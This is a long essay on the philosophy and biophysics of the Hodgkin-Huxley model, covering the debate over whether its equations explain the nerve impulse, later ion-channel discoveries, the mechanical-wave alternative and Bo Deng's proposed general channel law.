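Craver starts from how Hodgkin and Huxley obtained n, m and h. They chose the formulas to fit the clamp records, and gave sodium two variables because two were easier to fit than one. Craver quotes Michael Mauk's remark that they could have described the conductances in lookup tables. Such tables could have produced the same impulse, and nobody would have taken them for parts of the membrane. Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, quotes a harsher judgment from the philosopher Jim Bogen, who calls the gating variables "uninterpreted weighting constants" and claims that equations obtained by curve fitting are "neither true nor false".

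Craver's next premise is that many other equations would have fitted the data. Hodgkin and Huxley thought so themselves, and Hodgkin later recalled realising that the electrical data would give "only very general information" about the kind of system involved. Craver infers that the success of n⁴ and m³h gave them no reason to believe in the gating particles. He compares their model with that of the ancient astronomer Ptolemy, in which each planet moves round a small circle, called an epicycle, and the centre of that circle moves round a larger one. People could use Ptolemy's model to predict a planet's position without believing that epicycles exist. Newton, by contrast, presented his theory of gravity as an account of why the planets move as they do.

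The remaining premise is that equations alone don't settle what causes what. A pendulum's period T and length L obey $T = k\sqrt{L}$, where k is a constant, which can be rewritten as $L = T^2/k^2$. Lengthening the string slows the swing, but slowing the swing by some other means does not lengthen the string, and neither form of the equation shows this. Similarly, the 1952 equations make conductance a function of voltage, but the claim that voltage is the cause and conductance the effect has to be added to them.

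Craver's conclusion is milder than the comparison with Ptolemy suggests. Hodgkin and Huxley knew that the impulse comes from changes in permeability, and that ions flow towards their equilibrium potentials. Craver counts this background knowledge as a sketch of the mechanism, and therefore a partial explanation. He also grants that the equations carry "considerable explanatory weight" once someone adds the circuit diagram and the details of how membranes and channels work. The equations themselves do not explain why the conductances change as they do.

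### Curve fitting and model fitting

Weber and Pence have each replied to the premise about fitting. Weber (2006), in *Causes without Mechanisms*, argues that neither the fitting nor Hodgkin and Huxley's false assumptions about the mechanism affect whether the model explains. Pence argues that the critics have misdescribed the kind of fitting Hodgkin and Huxley did.

In *curve fitting*, as Pence uses the term, a researcher adjusts a stock function, such as a straight line, until it passes close to the data. The line's slope and intercept don't represent anything in particular. In *model fitting*, the researcher starts with a hypothesis about how a system works and uses data to estimate the quantities in it. For example, someone might assume that a cup of tea loses heat in proportion to how much hotter it is than the room, then measure its temperature every minute to estimate the constant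 of proportionality.

Hodgkin and Huxley did the same, according to Pence. They had theoretical reasons for making the conductances depend on voltage rather than current, and they had the particles in mind before they chose formulas for α and β. The exponents stood for numbers of particles, and a wrong number need not ruin the explanation. Someone who says that a ball thrown at 30 miles per hour broke a window is still right about what broke it if the ball's speed was really 40.

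This distinction is useful, but different parts of the 1952 model fall on different sides of it. The equation for dn/dt rests on a hypothesis. Convenience played a much larger part in the choice of formulas for the rates and in the decision to give sodium two variables, which was a choice between two arrangements of the system. Pence describes the causal picture as already in place, with only a few parameters left to find. That is a fair account of the potassium equation, but it overstates how much of the causal picture was in place for sodium.

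Pence has a better answer on the rates. α and β are the chances per unit of time that a particle changes position, so saying that they depend on voltage means saying that voltage makes a change more or less likely. That is a causal claim, whatever the formula. Critics who also demand an explanation of why the probabilities have the values they do will have to reject probabilistic causal claims in general, along with much current work on ion channels, where researchers still don't derive these rates from molecular detail.

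Pence thinks that Hodgkin and Huxley's warning about rival equations expressed a temporary lack of evidence. On this reading, they had to choose between first-order and higher-order equations, and the data favoured neither. Pence argues that a claim can have equally good rivals when someone first proposes it and still be causal. That argument is sound, but the reading is probably too narrow, since Hodgkin and Huxley wrote of equations "of very different form". Either way, the rivals mean that nobody in 1952 had good evidence for the particular particles in the model, and Pence does not claim otherwise.

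### Causes and interventions

Scientists rarely say that an equation is causal, because the experiments and the surrounding text usually make it obvious. Pence finds plenty of causal language in the 1952 paper. For example, Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that the entry of sodium and the loss of potassium are "consequent on" increases in conductance. Craver's point about algebra is correct, but it applies equally to Newton's equations, so it cannot be what makes the Hodgkin-Huxley equations resemble Ptolemy's.

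James Woodward offers a more direct test, on which a model explains to the extent that it correctly predicts what would happen if someone intervened on one thing and left the rest alone. *Explanation in Neurobiology* (Woodward 2014) applies this approach to the nervous system. In a passage Siegel and Craver quote from the published version, Woodward concludes that a model that passes this test "will count as explanatory even if it fails to be mechanistic".

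The 1952 equations answer many such questions. Each ion has its own equilibrium potential, so changing the sodium outside an axon should alter the sodium current at a given voltage but not the potassium current. The sodium and potassium conductances are independent at any given voltage, so blocking one should not affect the other, and later experiments with blocking agents confirmed this. Inactivation (h) is separate from activation (m), so it should be possible to remove inactivation and keep activation.

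The formulas predict what would happen if h were fixed at 1, although Hodgkin and Huxley had no way to test this. Suppose the clamp holds the membrane 100 mV above rest. Normally, h falls towards 0.0005 with a time constant of about 1 ms, and the sodium conductance is below 1% of its maximum after 5 ms. With h fixed at 1, the conductance should instead rise to m³, or about 99% of its maximum, and stay there.

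Enzymes later made this intervention possible. A 1973 paper by Armstrong, Bezanilla and Eduardo Rojas described the results as "not entirely consistent" with the equations, which wrongly make inactivation depend directly on voltage. Pence argues from this error that the equations have causal content, and that Bogen is therefore wrong to call them neither true nor false. The equations implied something partly false about axons treated with enzymes, whereas a mere summary of measurements on ordinary axons would have implied nothing about treated ones and so could not have been wrong about them.

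The argument works against Bogen, but less well against Craver. Snell's law relates the angle at which light meets a piece of glass to the angle at which it continues inside. The law correctly predicts how changing the first angle changes the second, so Craver accepts that it passes an intervention test. But it leaves out why light bends. A model can therefore predict the effects of interventions correctly without describing the mechanism, and a wrong prediction doesn't supply the missing description.

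Siegel and Craver adopt Woodward's test for causes but add that it cannot simply be applied to parts and wholes. For instance, removing a brain region may destroy someone's ability to complete a memory because the damage makes neighbouring tissue swell. The region itself may still have no role in memory.

### Physical laws and unification

Weber's position is roughly that one can concede Craver's point about n, m and h and still find an explanation in the rest of the model. The model contains *invariant* generalisations, which continue to hold under a range of interventions. It is also *modular*, meaning that one relationship in it can change while the others stay the same. Weber takes both criteria from Woodward and concludes that causal explanations don't need mechanisms in Craver's sense. He also defends "explanatory heteronomy", the view that the explanatory force of such a model comes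 from physical laws, here mainly Ohm's law and the Nernst equation.

Craver's *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model* (2008) is a reply to Weber. Craver argues that deriving a phenomenon from laws is not enough to explain it, and a short calculation supports him. Ohm's law and the Nernst equation apply just as well to a membrane whose conductances never change. If one freezes the three conductances at their resting values and calls their sum G, the equation for the membrane after a shock becomes

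$$C_M\frac{dV}{dt} = -G\,(V - V_{rest})$$

If a membrane's conductances are fixed, V returns exponentially to rest after any shock, however strong, with no threshold and no impulse. An axon differs from this membrane only in that its conductances depend on voltage, and in 1952 Hodgkin and Huxley took that dependence from the clamp records, not from a law of physics. Weber could correctly answer that the dependence is itself an invariant generalisation, but then the physical laws provide only part of the explanation.

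The philosopher Kenneth Schaffner values the model for how much it simplifies and unifies, and calls it an "emergent unifier". It uses various simplifications to explain the impulse at the level of the whole membrane, and does not reduce it to something smaller. Bogen builds on this idea in *The Hodgkin-Huxley Equations and the Concrete Model* (2008), arguing that much of the equations' importance comes from helping researchers apply results from squid axons to other neurons.

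Other researchers have reused the equations. Levy's *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?* describes the model that Connor and Stevens published in 1971 for the neurons of gastropods, the group that includes snails. They kept the form of the 1952 equation and added a second potassium current, which behaves somewhat like the sodium current. With this addition, the neuron's firing rate no longer jumps near the threshold.

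This flexibility doesn't clearly count in favour of the model as an explanation, since an astronomer could always add another epicycle to fit the observations. The extra current is more than an epicycle if the membrane contains a separate route for it, and finding that out requires looking for parts.

### Leaving the molecules out

Levy agrees with Craver that explaining a cell's behaviour can mean showing how it arises from what underlies it, but he argues that Hodgkin and Huxley did this. In Levy's view, their model is an *abstraction*, which Craver has mistaken for a sketch. A sketch has gaps because its makers lacked information, and filling them improves it, whereas an abstraction omits details because they are irrelevant to the question, and putting them back may only get in the way.

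Levy's question is how events at single molecules add up to the behaviour of a whole cell. To answer it, Hodgkin and Huxley needed only what he calls the *discrete gating* picture. The membrane contains many gates, each of which lets through one kind of ion. A gate is either open or closed and switches at random, with a probability that depends on the voltage but not on the other gates.

Suppose there are N gates, each with conductance γ when open, and each is open with probability p. The average total conductance is Nγp, and the typical size of the random fluctuations, as a fraction of that average, is

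$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}$$

In the model, the probability p that a gate is open is n⁴, which was 0.28 for axon 17 at 26 mV. With ten gates, the fluctuations would be about 50% of the average, and the record would jump irregularly. With a million gates, they would be about 0.16%, and the conductance would look smooth. A smooth equation can therefore describe a membrane in which every gate is either open or shut, and the calculation works whatever the gates are made of. Levy compares it to population genetics, where one can explain the spread of a gene without describing each organism in detail.

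Hodgkin and Huxley also had more evidence for discrete gating than for the particles. They had ruled out the carriers they began with. They had also found that temperature changes how fast the conductances change but not their maximum values, as one would expect if warmth makes gates switch faster without adding more gates. Recordings from single channels later confirmed discrete gating, and the people who made them didn't need to know a channel's structure.

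Levy's claim that the abstraction was deliberate is less well supported. He concedes that Hodgkin and Huxley never explicitly stated the discrete gating picture, and that they had originally been looking for the molecular mechanism. Pence adds that Huxley's Nobel lecture still described the equations as "a first approximation" to the mechanism on the molecular scale. Hodgkin and Huxley seem to have left the molecules out mainly because they had to, but the model can still work well as an abstraction whatever their reasons were.

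Singam and Saraswat, in *Is the Hodgkin-Huxley Model an Incomplete Explanation of the Action Potential?*, side with Craver. They object that abstract features don't let anyone manipulate and control particular things in the world, and are useful instead for purposes such as building simulations or artificial nerves. I think this goes too far. If the gates are discrete and independent, a poison that disables half of the sodium gates will halve the maximum sodium conductance, and the effect on the impulse can then be calculated from the equations. But the abstraction gives no clue about which poison would do this, because that depends on what the gates are.

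Siegel and Craver come close to conceding Levy's main point. When discussing models of memory, they accept that a model can leave out the specific parts, represent how the mechanism is organised, and still be a genuine constitutive explanation, "however incomplete and unsatisfying". By that standard, discrete gating is enough to make the 1952 model a genuine constitutive explanation.

### Where the parties agree

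Part of the remaining disagreement is over what "the action potential" refers to. In what Pence calls the thin sense, it is the voltage spike that physiologists had known since the nineteenth century, along with effects such as the refractory period and anode break, and the model explains it. In the thick sense, it includes the molecular processes in the membrane, and Pence accepts that the model is a sketch of those. Levy doubts that such distinctions help much, because one can always redefine afterwards what a model was meant to explain. Still, Pence's reading is favoured by the phenomena that Hodgkin and Huxley listed and calculated, which were all electrical or concerned the movement of ions rather than the structure of molecules.

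Nobody in the debate disputes that the equations predict the impulse very well, or that the impulse results from voltage-dependent changes in permeability. Nobody claims that the 1952 model gives the molecular mechanism by which voltage changes the permeability. Craver treats this omission as the central defect. Levy says that the model addresses a different question, though he too thinks that knowledge of the gating mechanism is plainly valuable.

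Physiologists eventually identified the ion channels, and Craver admits in a footnote that some aspects of the fitted equations turned out to correspond to features of the channels. He calls the correspondence imperfect and "merely fortuitous". That seems a little unfair to Hodgkin and Huxley, since they raised n to a power to match a real delay of the kind that a gate with several moving parts would produce.

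## What was found beneath the equations

Taken literally, the 1952 equations describe a membrane with separate routes for sodium and potassium. Charged particles that move independently of one another open these routes, and another particle, h, closes the sodium route in response to voltage alone. Hodgkin and Huxley did not claim that all of this was true, but the description is specific enough to test, and physiologists have been testing it since.

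### Two pores made of protein

The equations give sodium and potassium separate conductances. Poisons provided evidence that the two ions also pass through separate openings. Tetrodotoxin, found in some marine fish, stops the sodium current and leaves the potassium current alone, while tetraethylammonium (TEA) does the reverse. The currents alone could not show this, because a single opening that let sodium through first and potassium afterwards could have produced much the same ones.

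Researchers took longer to establish that the two routes are pores. Catacuzzeno, Michelucci and Franciolini (2025), in *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*, give most of the credit to Bertil Hille and Clay Armstrong. Hille tested different ions at the node of Ranvier, a bare gap in the fatty sheath around some nerve fibres. He found that at least ten kinds of positive ion could pass through the sodium route and four through the potassium route. He estimated from the ions' sizes that the sodium pore measures 3.1 by 5.1 ångströms at its narrowest (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre).

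Hydroxyguanidinium passed through the sodium pore, but the smaller methylammonium did not, and neither did any other ion with a methyl group, so size was not the only factor. A thick coat of water would mask the effect of a methyl group, so the ions had to shed some of their water and touch the wall of the pore.

Armstrong replaced one of TEA's four short arms with a chain of nine carbon atoms and put the new molecule, C9, inside a squid axon. During a depolarising step, the potassium current rose and then fell, instead of staying high. C9 apparently entered and blocked the pore only after the pore had opened. The block cleared faster with more potassium outside the axon or a stronger hyperpolarisation, as expected if incoming potassium pushes C9 back out. These results are hard to explain if a carrier ferries ions across the membrane.

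Many physiologists remained unconvinced. When Hille showed Kenneth Cole a review of the evidence in 1970, Cole worried that Hille was "pushing some of the arguments in [his] channel rather far". Later, William Agnew and colleagues used tetrodotoxin's tight binding to extract a large protein from the electric organ of the electric eel. The protein conducted sodium when researchers inserted it into artificial membranes.

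### One channel at a time

The conductances in the equations vary smoothly, although a membrane containing many gates that are each either open or shut would give smooth curves too. Random fluctuations in the current offered a way to tell. Suppose there are N channels, each passing a current i when open, and each is open with probability p. The mean current is I = Nip, and its variance is

$$\sigma^2 = N i^2 p(1-p) = iI - \frac{I^2}{N}$$

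Measuring the mean and variance at several levels of current therefore gives both i and N, even if the current through one channel is too small to record.

Franco Conti and colleagues used fluctuations to estimate that the squid axon has 330 sodium channels per square micrometre. A year later, a similar analysis at the node of Ranvier gave 7 to 9 picosiemens for a single sodium channel. At 8 picosiemens each, 330 channels per square micrometre would provide about 260 millisiemens per square centimetre, roughly twice the maximum that Hodgkin and Huxley had used. The agreement is reasonable, given that the single-channel figure did not come from squid. The calculation also gives the maximum conductance a physical meaning, as the number of channels times the conductance of one.

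In 1976 Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann directly recorded the current through single channels. They pressed a glass pipette with an opening a few micrometres wide against a frog muscle fibre, so it collected current from only a tiny patch of membrane. The current jumped between levels a few picoamperes apart as channels opened and closed.

These channels respond to a chemical messenger, not to voltage, so recording them did not test the 1952 equations. The more relevant test came when Neher and Sigworth recorded single sodium channels. *Two scientific perspectives on nerve signal propagation* (Holland, de Regt and Drukarch, 2024) reports that the average of many such records had the same characteristics as the sodium current through a large area of membrane. The quantity m³h can therefore be interpreted as the probability that a channel is open.

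### The current carried by the gates

If m stands for charged particles, they must produce a current of their own as they move. Hodgkin and Huxley looked for this current at sodium's equilibrium potential, where no sodium current could mask it, and found nothing. They inferred that it could be at most a few per cent of the peak sodium current. It is about 2%, according to *Fifty years of gating currents and channel gating* (Catacuzzeno, Conti and Franciolini, 2023).

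Armstrong and Francisco Bezanilla tried and failed to record this *gating current* in 1971. They could remove the sodium current with tetrodotoxin and by replacing sodium with ions that hardly cross the membrane, but the much larger current that charges the membrane's capacitance remained. The following summer they applied a positive voltage step and an equal negative one, and added the two records together. This cancels the currents of an ordinary capacitor but not the gating current, because at negative voltages the particles are already at the inner end of their travel and a further negative step can hardly move them. What remained was a small outward current that came just before the sodium current. They published it in 1973, a few months after Schneider and Chandler had reported a similar current in frog muscle.

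Armstrong and Bezanilla (1974), in *Charge Movement Associated with the Opening and Closing of the Activation Gates*, connected the gating current to the sodium channel rather than to some other charged molecule in the membrane. They used three treatments that reversibly block the sodium current (zinc inside the axon, a prolonged depolarisation and a short positive pulse beforehand), and all three also blocked the gating current.

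So there were charged gates, as the equations suggested, but their timing was wrong. The gating current should be proportional to dm/dt. When the voltage returns to a very negative value, m falls towards zero with time constant τ, which gives

$$I_{gating} \propto e^{-t/\tau}, \qquad g_{Na} \propto m^3 \propto e^{-3t/\tau}$$

If the three particles moved independently, as the Hodgkin-Huxley model assumes, the sodium current should disappear three times as fast as the gating current. A channel shuts as soon as one particle leaves, but the gating current continues while the other two travel back. In the experiments, the gating current rarely took more than 1.2 times as long as the sodium current to disappear, so the particles could not be moving independently.

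The gating current should also have appeared instantly when the clamp depolarised the axon, then decayed as a single exponential. For large voltage steps, however, it took tens of microseconds to rise. Bezanilla and colleagues later traced much of this delay in squid to the cells wrapped around the axon, which kept the voltage from changing evenly. But the current also rose gradually in other axons, and very clearly in potassium channels, where there was less reason to suspect an artefact. The decay had at least two components. The slow rise and the decay both suggested that a gate passes through intermediate positions instead of making a single jump.

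### How inactivation depends on opening

Pronase, the enzyme that removes inactivation, cuts proteins. In *Destruction of Sodium Conductance Inactivation in Squid Axons Perfused with Pronase*, Armstrong, Bezanilla and Rojas (1973) passed the enzyme through the inside of the axon and found that activation kept its voltage dependence and the channels still shut at the normal speed when the axon returned to rest. The enzyme's effect on each channel was probably all-or-none, so a channel inactivated normally until it lost its inactivation gate. They suggested that this gate is a protein attached to the inner end of the channel, where the enzyme can easily reach it.

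This confirmed that activation and inactivation are separable, but not that they are independent, as the 1952 equations assume. Inactivation could depend on activation happening first, even if removing inactivation leaves activation unchanged.

In *Inactivation of the sodium channel. I. Sodium current experiments*, Bezanilla and Armstrong (1977) used pronase and found a lag in inactivation of several hundred microseconds. They also found that holding axons at −140 mV before depolarising them delayed both activation and inactivation. If h were independent of activation, it would have started to fall at the usual time. They concluded that channels have to open before they can inactivate.

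The companion paper, Armstrong and Bezanilla (1977), *Inactivation of the sodium channel. II. Gating current experiments*, reported two further problems for h. A gate that responds directly to voltage must move charge, but no part of the gating current had the time course of inactivation. Inactivation also interfered with the activation gates. After a very short depolarisation, about as much gating charge returned as had moved out. With longer depolarisations, the fraction that returned promptly fell to about a third, at the same rate as the channels inactivated. The rest returned as the channels recovered. With pronase, all of the charge returned promptly.

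Armstrong and Bezanilla proposed that part of the channel protein hangs from the inside like a ball on a chain and plugs the open pore, much as C9 plugs the potassium channel. While the ball is in place, most of the activation charge cannot return.

This also explains why inactivation looks voltage-dependent. Suppose the ball plugs each open channel at a fixed rate of one per millisecond, and that opening and closing are much faster than this. If a small depolarisation opens 10% of the channels that are not yet inactivated, inactivation proceeds at 0.1 per millisecond, with a time constant of 10 ms. If a larger one opens 90% of them, the time constant is about 1.1 ms. Inactivation is faster in the second case because the voltage has opened more channels for the ball to plug, even though the plugging rate per open channel is the same.

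The 1977 account was too simple in places. Channels can also inactivate without having opened, and Stimers, Bezanilla and Taylor concluded in *Sodium channel activation in the squid giant axon. Steady state properties* (1985) that inactivation must be slightly voltage-dependent after all. The ideas of a plug and of coupling between activation and inactivation have held up. Mutation experiments later located the plug in the stretch of protein linking the third and fourth of the channel's four domains. Replacing three water-repelling amino acids there with polar ones abolished inactivation. A short peptide containing the same three amino acids could inactivate channels when applied from inside, though with noticeably different timing.

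### Sequences and the voltage sensor

In 1984 Shosaku Numa's laboratory published the amino-acid sequence of the electric eel's sodium channel. The channel is a single chain of more than 1,800 amino acids with four similar domains, each of which appeared to cross the membrane six times. The fourth crossing, S4, has four to seven positive charges, separated by pairs of uncharged amino acids. A row of positive charges inside an oily membrane was an obvious candidate for the gating particle. The fruit fly's Shaker potassium channel has the same plan, except that it consists of four separate protein subunits.

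The exponents can be compared fairly directly with the structure of the channels. The potassium term, n⁴, assumes four similar particles, and a typical voltage-gated potassium channel has four subunits with one S4 segment each. The sodium channel also has four S4 segments, but the equations use m³. Baron Chanda and Bezanilla attached fluorescent labels to each S4 and found that the segments in the first three domains move quickly and the one in the fourth moves more slowly. The sodium current starts to rise before the fourth segment has visibly moved. That segment's movement probably accounts for the slow part of the gating current. Some researchers had attributed the slow part to h until it was found to persist after treatment with pronase.

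*The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels* (Catacuzzeno and Franciolini, 2022) calls the two exponents a "remarkable prediction". That is generous, since Hodgkin and Huxley chose the fourth power partly to save trouble and thought a fifth or sixth might have fitted better. The particles are real and the count is right for potassium, but each particle makes several moves where the equations give it only one. The extra moves lengthen the delay before a channel opens, which is probably why the fourth power gave too little delay.

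The variable h has no comparable physical match. The sodium channel has an inactivation gate that an experimenter can cut off, but this gate is not a charged particle that moves with voltage independently of the other gates.

Hodgkin and Huxley's estimates of the amount of charge were also wrong, though they had given them as minimums. They calculated from the steepness of the conductance curves that opening a potassium channel moves the equivalent of 4.5 elementary charges across the membrane, and opening a sodium channel moves the equivalent of 6. This method underestimates the charge when it moves in several steps. Aggarwal and MacKinnon measured the total gating charge in cells making Shaker channels and divided it by the number of channels, which they counted with a radioactive toxin. They got 13.6 charges per channel, and other methods give 12 to 14.

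Aggarwal and MacKinnon also replaced the charged amino acids of S4 one at a time. Neutralising any one of the outermost four reduced the gating charge by about four elementary charges, or one per subunit, as expected if each of these charges crosses the whole membrane voltage. Another group found reductions of five to seven, which is more than the four removed charges could account for, so their mutations must have altered the gating in other ways too.

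To find out which way S4 moves in a sodium channel, Richard Horn and colleagues replaced some of its charged amino acids with cysteine and applied a chemical that binds to cysteine. At two of these positions, the chemical could reach the cysteine only from inside the cell when the membrane was hyperpolarised, and from outside after depolarisation. S4 evidently carries these positions across the barrier between the solutions inside and outside the cell.

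Researchers agreed less about how far S4 moves. In the *sliding helix* model of 1986, S4 moves outwards by about 13.5 ångströms while turning, and its positive charges pair with one negative charge after another on the neighbouring segments. Bezanilla's group used light-sensitive molecules whose signals depend on the distance between them. The group measured a movement of less than 2 ångströms and proposed that S4 mainly rotates. Later measurements of the same kind, at more positions, gave a distance closer to 10 ångströms.

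The first crystal structure of a voltage-gated channel suggested a different motion, with S4 swinging through the membrane's lipids like a paddle. Later structures looked different, probably because the first channel had been distorted by being crystallised without lipids and with an antibody attached. That atomic structure was a less accurate guide to S4 than some of the indirect experiments.

Most crystal structures show the sensor in its activated position, because there is no voltage across a membrane protein in a crystal. In 2019 William Catterall's laboratory determined the resting structure of a bacterial sodium channel, using mutations that keep the sensor at rest even at 0 mV and chemical bonds that lock it there. S4 was about 11.5 ångströms further in than in the activated structure. In their model, three charges per sensor cross a water-repelling constriction, where nearly all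 of the voltage falls over about 10 ångströms. This broadly supports the sliding helix, at least for a mutated bacterial channel.

In the current account, depolarisation lets S4 move outwards through this constriction in steps, and a linker passes the movement to the segments that form the pore. Simulations and chemical-bridging experiments on potassium channels both suggest that each sensor has five positions. Researchers still disagree about where the outermost charge sits at rest, possibly because different experiments have captured different resting positions.

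### Models with more states

Independent gates could not reproduce these findings, so physiologists turned to *Markov models*. Such a model lists the states a channel can be in and gives a rate for each move between them. The rates can depend on voltage, but not on how the channel got into its present state. A simplified sodium channel might look like this, where C is closed, O is open and I is inactivated:

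$$\begin{array}{ccccccc}
C_1 & \rightleftharpoons & C_2 & \rightleftharpoons & C_3 & \rightleftharpoons & O \\
 & & & & \updownarrow & & \updownarrow \\
 & & & & I_1 & \rightleftharpoons & I_2
\end{array}$$

The 1952 equations are a special case of this kind of model, in which the states in the top row have zero, one, two and three activating particles in position. If the particles are independent, the forward rates must be 3α, 2α and α, because any particle still out of position can move next. The backward rates, starting from C₂, are β, 2β and 3β. An independent h would add an inactivated partner below every state in the top row, with the same pair of vertical rates for each. In the diagram, however, the channel has to get most of the way to opening before it can inactivate, so inactivation depends on activation.

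A published scheme for the squid sodium channel has five closed states, and its first three steps have equal forward rates and equal backward rates. If the particles were independent, the first step back from the open state would be three times as fast as the last, so the channel would shut long before all of its gating charge had returned. Dropping this pattern of rates lowered the ratio of the charge's decay time to the current's from 3 to about 1.2, which matches the observed ratio.

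Richard Aldrich and colleagues modeled the Shaker channel as having four identical sensors. Each sensor takes two steps independently of the others, and then all four cooperate in a final step that opens the pore. Two steps give each sensor three possible positions, and because the sensors are identical, these make 15 distinct combinations. The open state brings the total to 16 states, compared with only five in the n⁴ model.

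Researchers fit these models too. They choose the number of states and adjust the rates until the calculated currents match the recorded ones, and an extra state can nearly always improve the match. Aldrich's model reproduced the ionic currents very well but the gating currents less well, so another group added a second cooperative step. A rival model, with eight states in a row and no independent sensors, reproduced some features of the gating current even better. According to Catacuzzeno and colleagues, opinion turned against this rival because crystal structures showed the four sensors far apart at the edges of the channel, where it is hard to see how they could be linked at every step.

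Researchers can compare the states of a fitted Markov model with a known protein, a check that Hodgkin and Huxley lacked. The sodium scheme fails part of this check, because the charges assigned to its steps (1.5 for each of the first three, then 0.4 and 1.9) add up to 6.8, about half of the 12 to 14 measured by other methods, and nobody is sure why.

The size of the individual steps posed a similar problem. Conti and Walter Stühmer estimated from fluctuations in the gating current that charge moves in packets of about 2.3 elementary charges, whereas the structures suggest that charges cross one at a time. Catacuzzeno and colleagues simulated a sensor with a separate barrier for each charge. When they filtered the simulated current as the recording equipment would have, charges crossing in quick succession merged, and the usual analysis gave an estimate of 2.1. With less filtering, the estimate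 fell towards 1. The simulation shows that the old measurement is compatible with charges crossing singly, but it is not independent evidence that they do, because the model assumed a separate barrier for each charge.

### The impulse as a mechanical wave

All of this work assumes that the impulse is electrical, but a small group of biophysicists thinks the electrical change is only one aspect of a mechanical wave. They base this view on observations that Hodgkin and Huxley's equations leave out. As an impulse passes, the axon releases heat and then reabsorbs much of it. It also swells slightly and shortens, then recovers. The swelling does not contradict the equations, which have no mechanical terms, but the reabsorbed heat is harder to reconcile with them. Hodgkin described the temperature changes as the most puzzling observation of this kind.

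The rival theory builds on work by the physicist Konrad Kaufmann in the 1980s. It treats the membrane as a material close to a phase transition between a fluid and a denser gel. A stimulus pushes a small region into the gel phase, and the compression travels along the membrane as a sound pulse. The membrane gives off heat as it becomes a gel and reabsorbs it as it melts. The pulse also changes the membrane's thickness and area, and therefore its capacitance.

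Capacitance is where this theory conflicts most directly with the 1952 equations. The charge on a capacitor is Q = CV, so if both C and V can vary, the charging current is

$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = C\frac{dV}{dt} + V\frac{dC}{dt}$$

Hodgkin and Huxley left out the second term because their clamp records indicated a constant capacitance. Holland and colleagues explain that the critics accept this for a clamped axon but not for a travelling impulse. The critics also cite an experiment in which axons still produced impulses after most of their contents had been removed, and they take this as a sign that the signal travels in the membrane itself. The experiment is weak evidence against the electrical account, because on that account current could still flow through the fluid that replaced the contents.

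The mechanical theory has weaknesses of its own. *Spark or Sound* (2026), a review sympathetic to it, concedes that the theory does not yet have a comprehensive mathematical model and that some of the supporting experiments are contested. The theory also explains little about the molecular results. Neutralising a charge on S4 changes how much charge a channel moves, and changing three amino acids in a linker abolishes inactivation. The electrical account explains both results by what the altered parts do, while a theory based on the bulk properties of the membrane would need an additional explanation.

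Other researchers have replied by extending the electrical model. Engelbrecht, Tamm and Peets (2026), in *On phenomenology of physical effects in axons*, assume that the electrical signal generates the mechanical and thermal effects. For the heat that is released and reabsorbed, they introduce a variable Ω, driven by the ionic current J:

$$\frac{d\Omega}{dt} + \varepsilon\,\Omega = \xi J$$

The heat source is proportional to −Ω. With coefficients fitted to measurements from 1958, the calculated temperature followed the recorded pattern rather well. So reabsorbed heat does not rule out an electrical impulse, but the equation does not identify what Ω represents physically. Engelbrecht and colleagues suggest chemical reactions that release and absorb heat, and they call Ω phenomenological, like n, m and h. Much like the conductances in 1952, the heat now has a fitted description but no established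 mechanism.

*Spark or Sound* attributes the lack of progress between the two camps mainly to different ideas of what counts as an explanation. Most neurophysiologists want to know which molecules do what. Supporters of the mechanical wave theory leave the molecules out because they want to derive the impulse from thermodynamic laws that apply to any membrane close to a phase change.

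## Mechanism as few hypotheses that hold for a whole type

Bo Deng agrees with Craver that the 1952 equations are only a fitted description. But while Craver asks what in the membrane the gating variables stand for, Deng wants to replace the fitted formulas with a law that holds for every ion channel.

### Deng's standard and his complaint

The generality criterion requires as few hypotheses as possible, each holding for everything of a given type. Deng cites Newton's law of gravitation, which he calls a perfect example, and David Goldman's 1943 derivation of the equilibrium potentials.

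The derivation is short. A positive ion inside the membrane diffuses towards where it is scarcer, and the electric field also pushes it. Let c be the ion's concentration, x the distance from the outer face, a the membrane's thickness, D the diffusion constant and μ the ion's mobility. At equilibrium the two flows cancel:

$$-D\frac{dc}{dx} - \mu c\,\frac{E}{a} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad E = \frac{D}{\mu}\ln\frac{c_{out}}{c_{in}}$$

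The equation used for potassium also gives sodium's potential from sodium's concentrations, because D/μ is about 25 mV for any ion with a single positive charge.

Deng's complaint about the 1952 model is that its hypothesis for sodium does not apply to potassium, or the other way round. This is only partly true. Both n and m obey the same first-order equation, and their rate functions have the same form:

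$$\alpha = \frac{k\,(v-v_0)}{1-e^{-(v-v_0)/10}}, \qquad \beta = c\,e^{-v/d}$$

Only the constants k, v₀, c and d differ. Hodgkin and Huxley also wrote that much of their discussion of sodium "applies equally" to potassium. They suggested that the potassium system might differ by letting through a different ion, being slower and not inactivating. So they had a common hypothesis for activation. The complaint does hold for the exponents, three and four, and for h, which only sodium has.

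### From a pump to four equations

Deng starts with the pump, the membrane protein that uses chemical energy to carry sodium out and potassium in. He had proposed his pump law in *Conceptual Circuit Models of Neurons* (2009), which treats ion pumps as one-way inductors. It makes the pump current change at a rate proportional to the electrical power, current times voltage:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \lambda I V$$

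Here λ is a constant. If the pump charges a capacitor, the capacitor's voltage opposes the charging and the sign becomes negative. This voltage then rises towards a limit, V∞, and the current decays. After some time, a battery of voltage V∞ connected through a suitable resistor charges the capacitor in nearly the same way. Deng takes this to justify the batteries in the 1952 circuit. He then balances the pump current against diffusion and obtains the equilibrium potential with Goldman's equation.

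For the channels, he assumes that a small change in voltage changes the conductance in proportion to the conductance already there:

$$\frac{dg}{dV} = \frac{g}{b} \quad\Rightarrow\quad g = \bar g\, e^{(V-E)/b}$$

The constant b is the number of millivolts that multiplies the conductance by e, and ḡ is the conductance at the ion's equilibrium potential. Deng uses this law for both sodium and potassium. For the gating current he reverses the sign, so that its conductance shrinks as the membrane depolarises. Since conductances take time to respond, he lets each one approach its exponential value at a fixed rate. This gives

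$$
\begin{aligned}
C\frac{dV}{dt} &= I_{ext} - \bar g_G h\,(V-E_G) - \bar g_{Na} m\,(V-E_{Na}) - \bar g_K n\,(V-E_K)\\
\frac{dn}{dt} &= \tau_K\left(e^{(V-E_K)/b_K}-n\right)\\
\frac{dm}{dt} &= \tau_{NaG}\left(e^{(V-E_{Na})/b_{Na}}-m\right)\\
\frac{dh}{dt} &= \tau_{NaG}\left(e^{-(V-E_G)/b_G}-h\right)
\end{aligned}
$$

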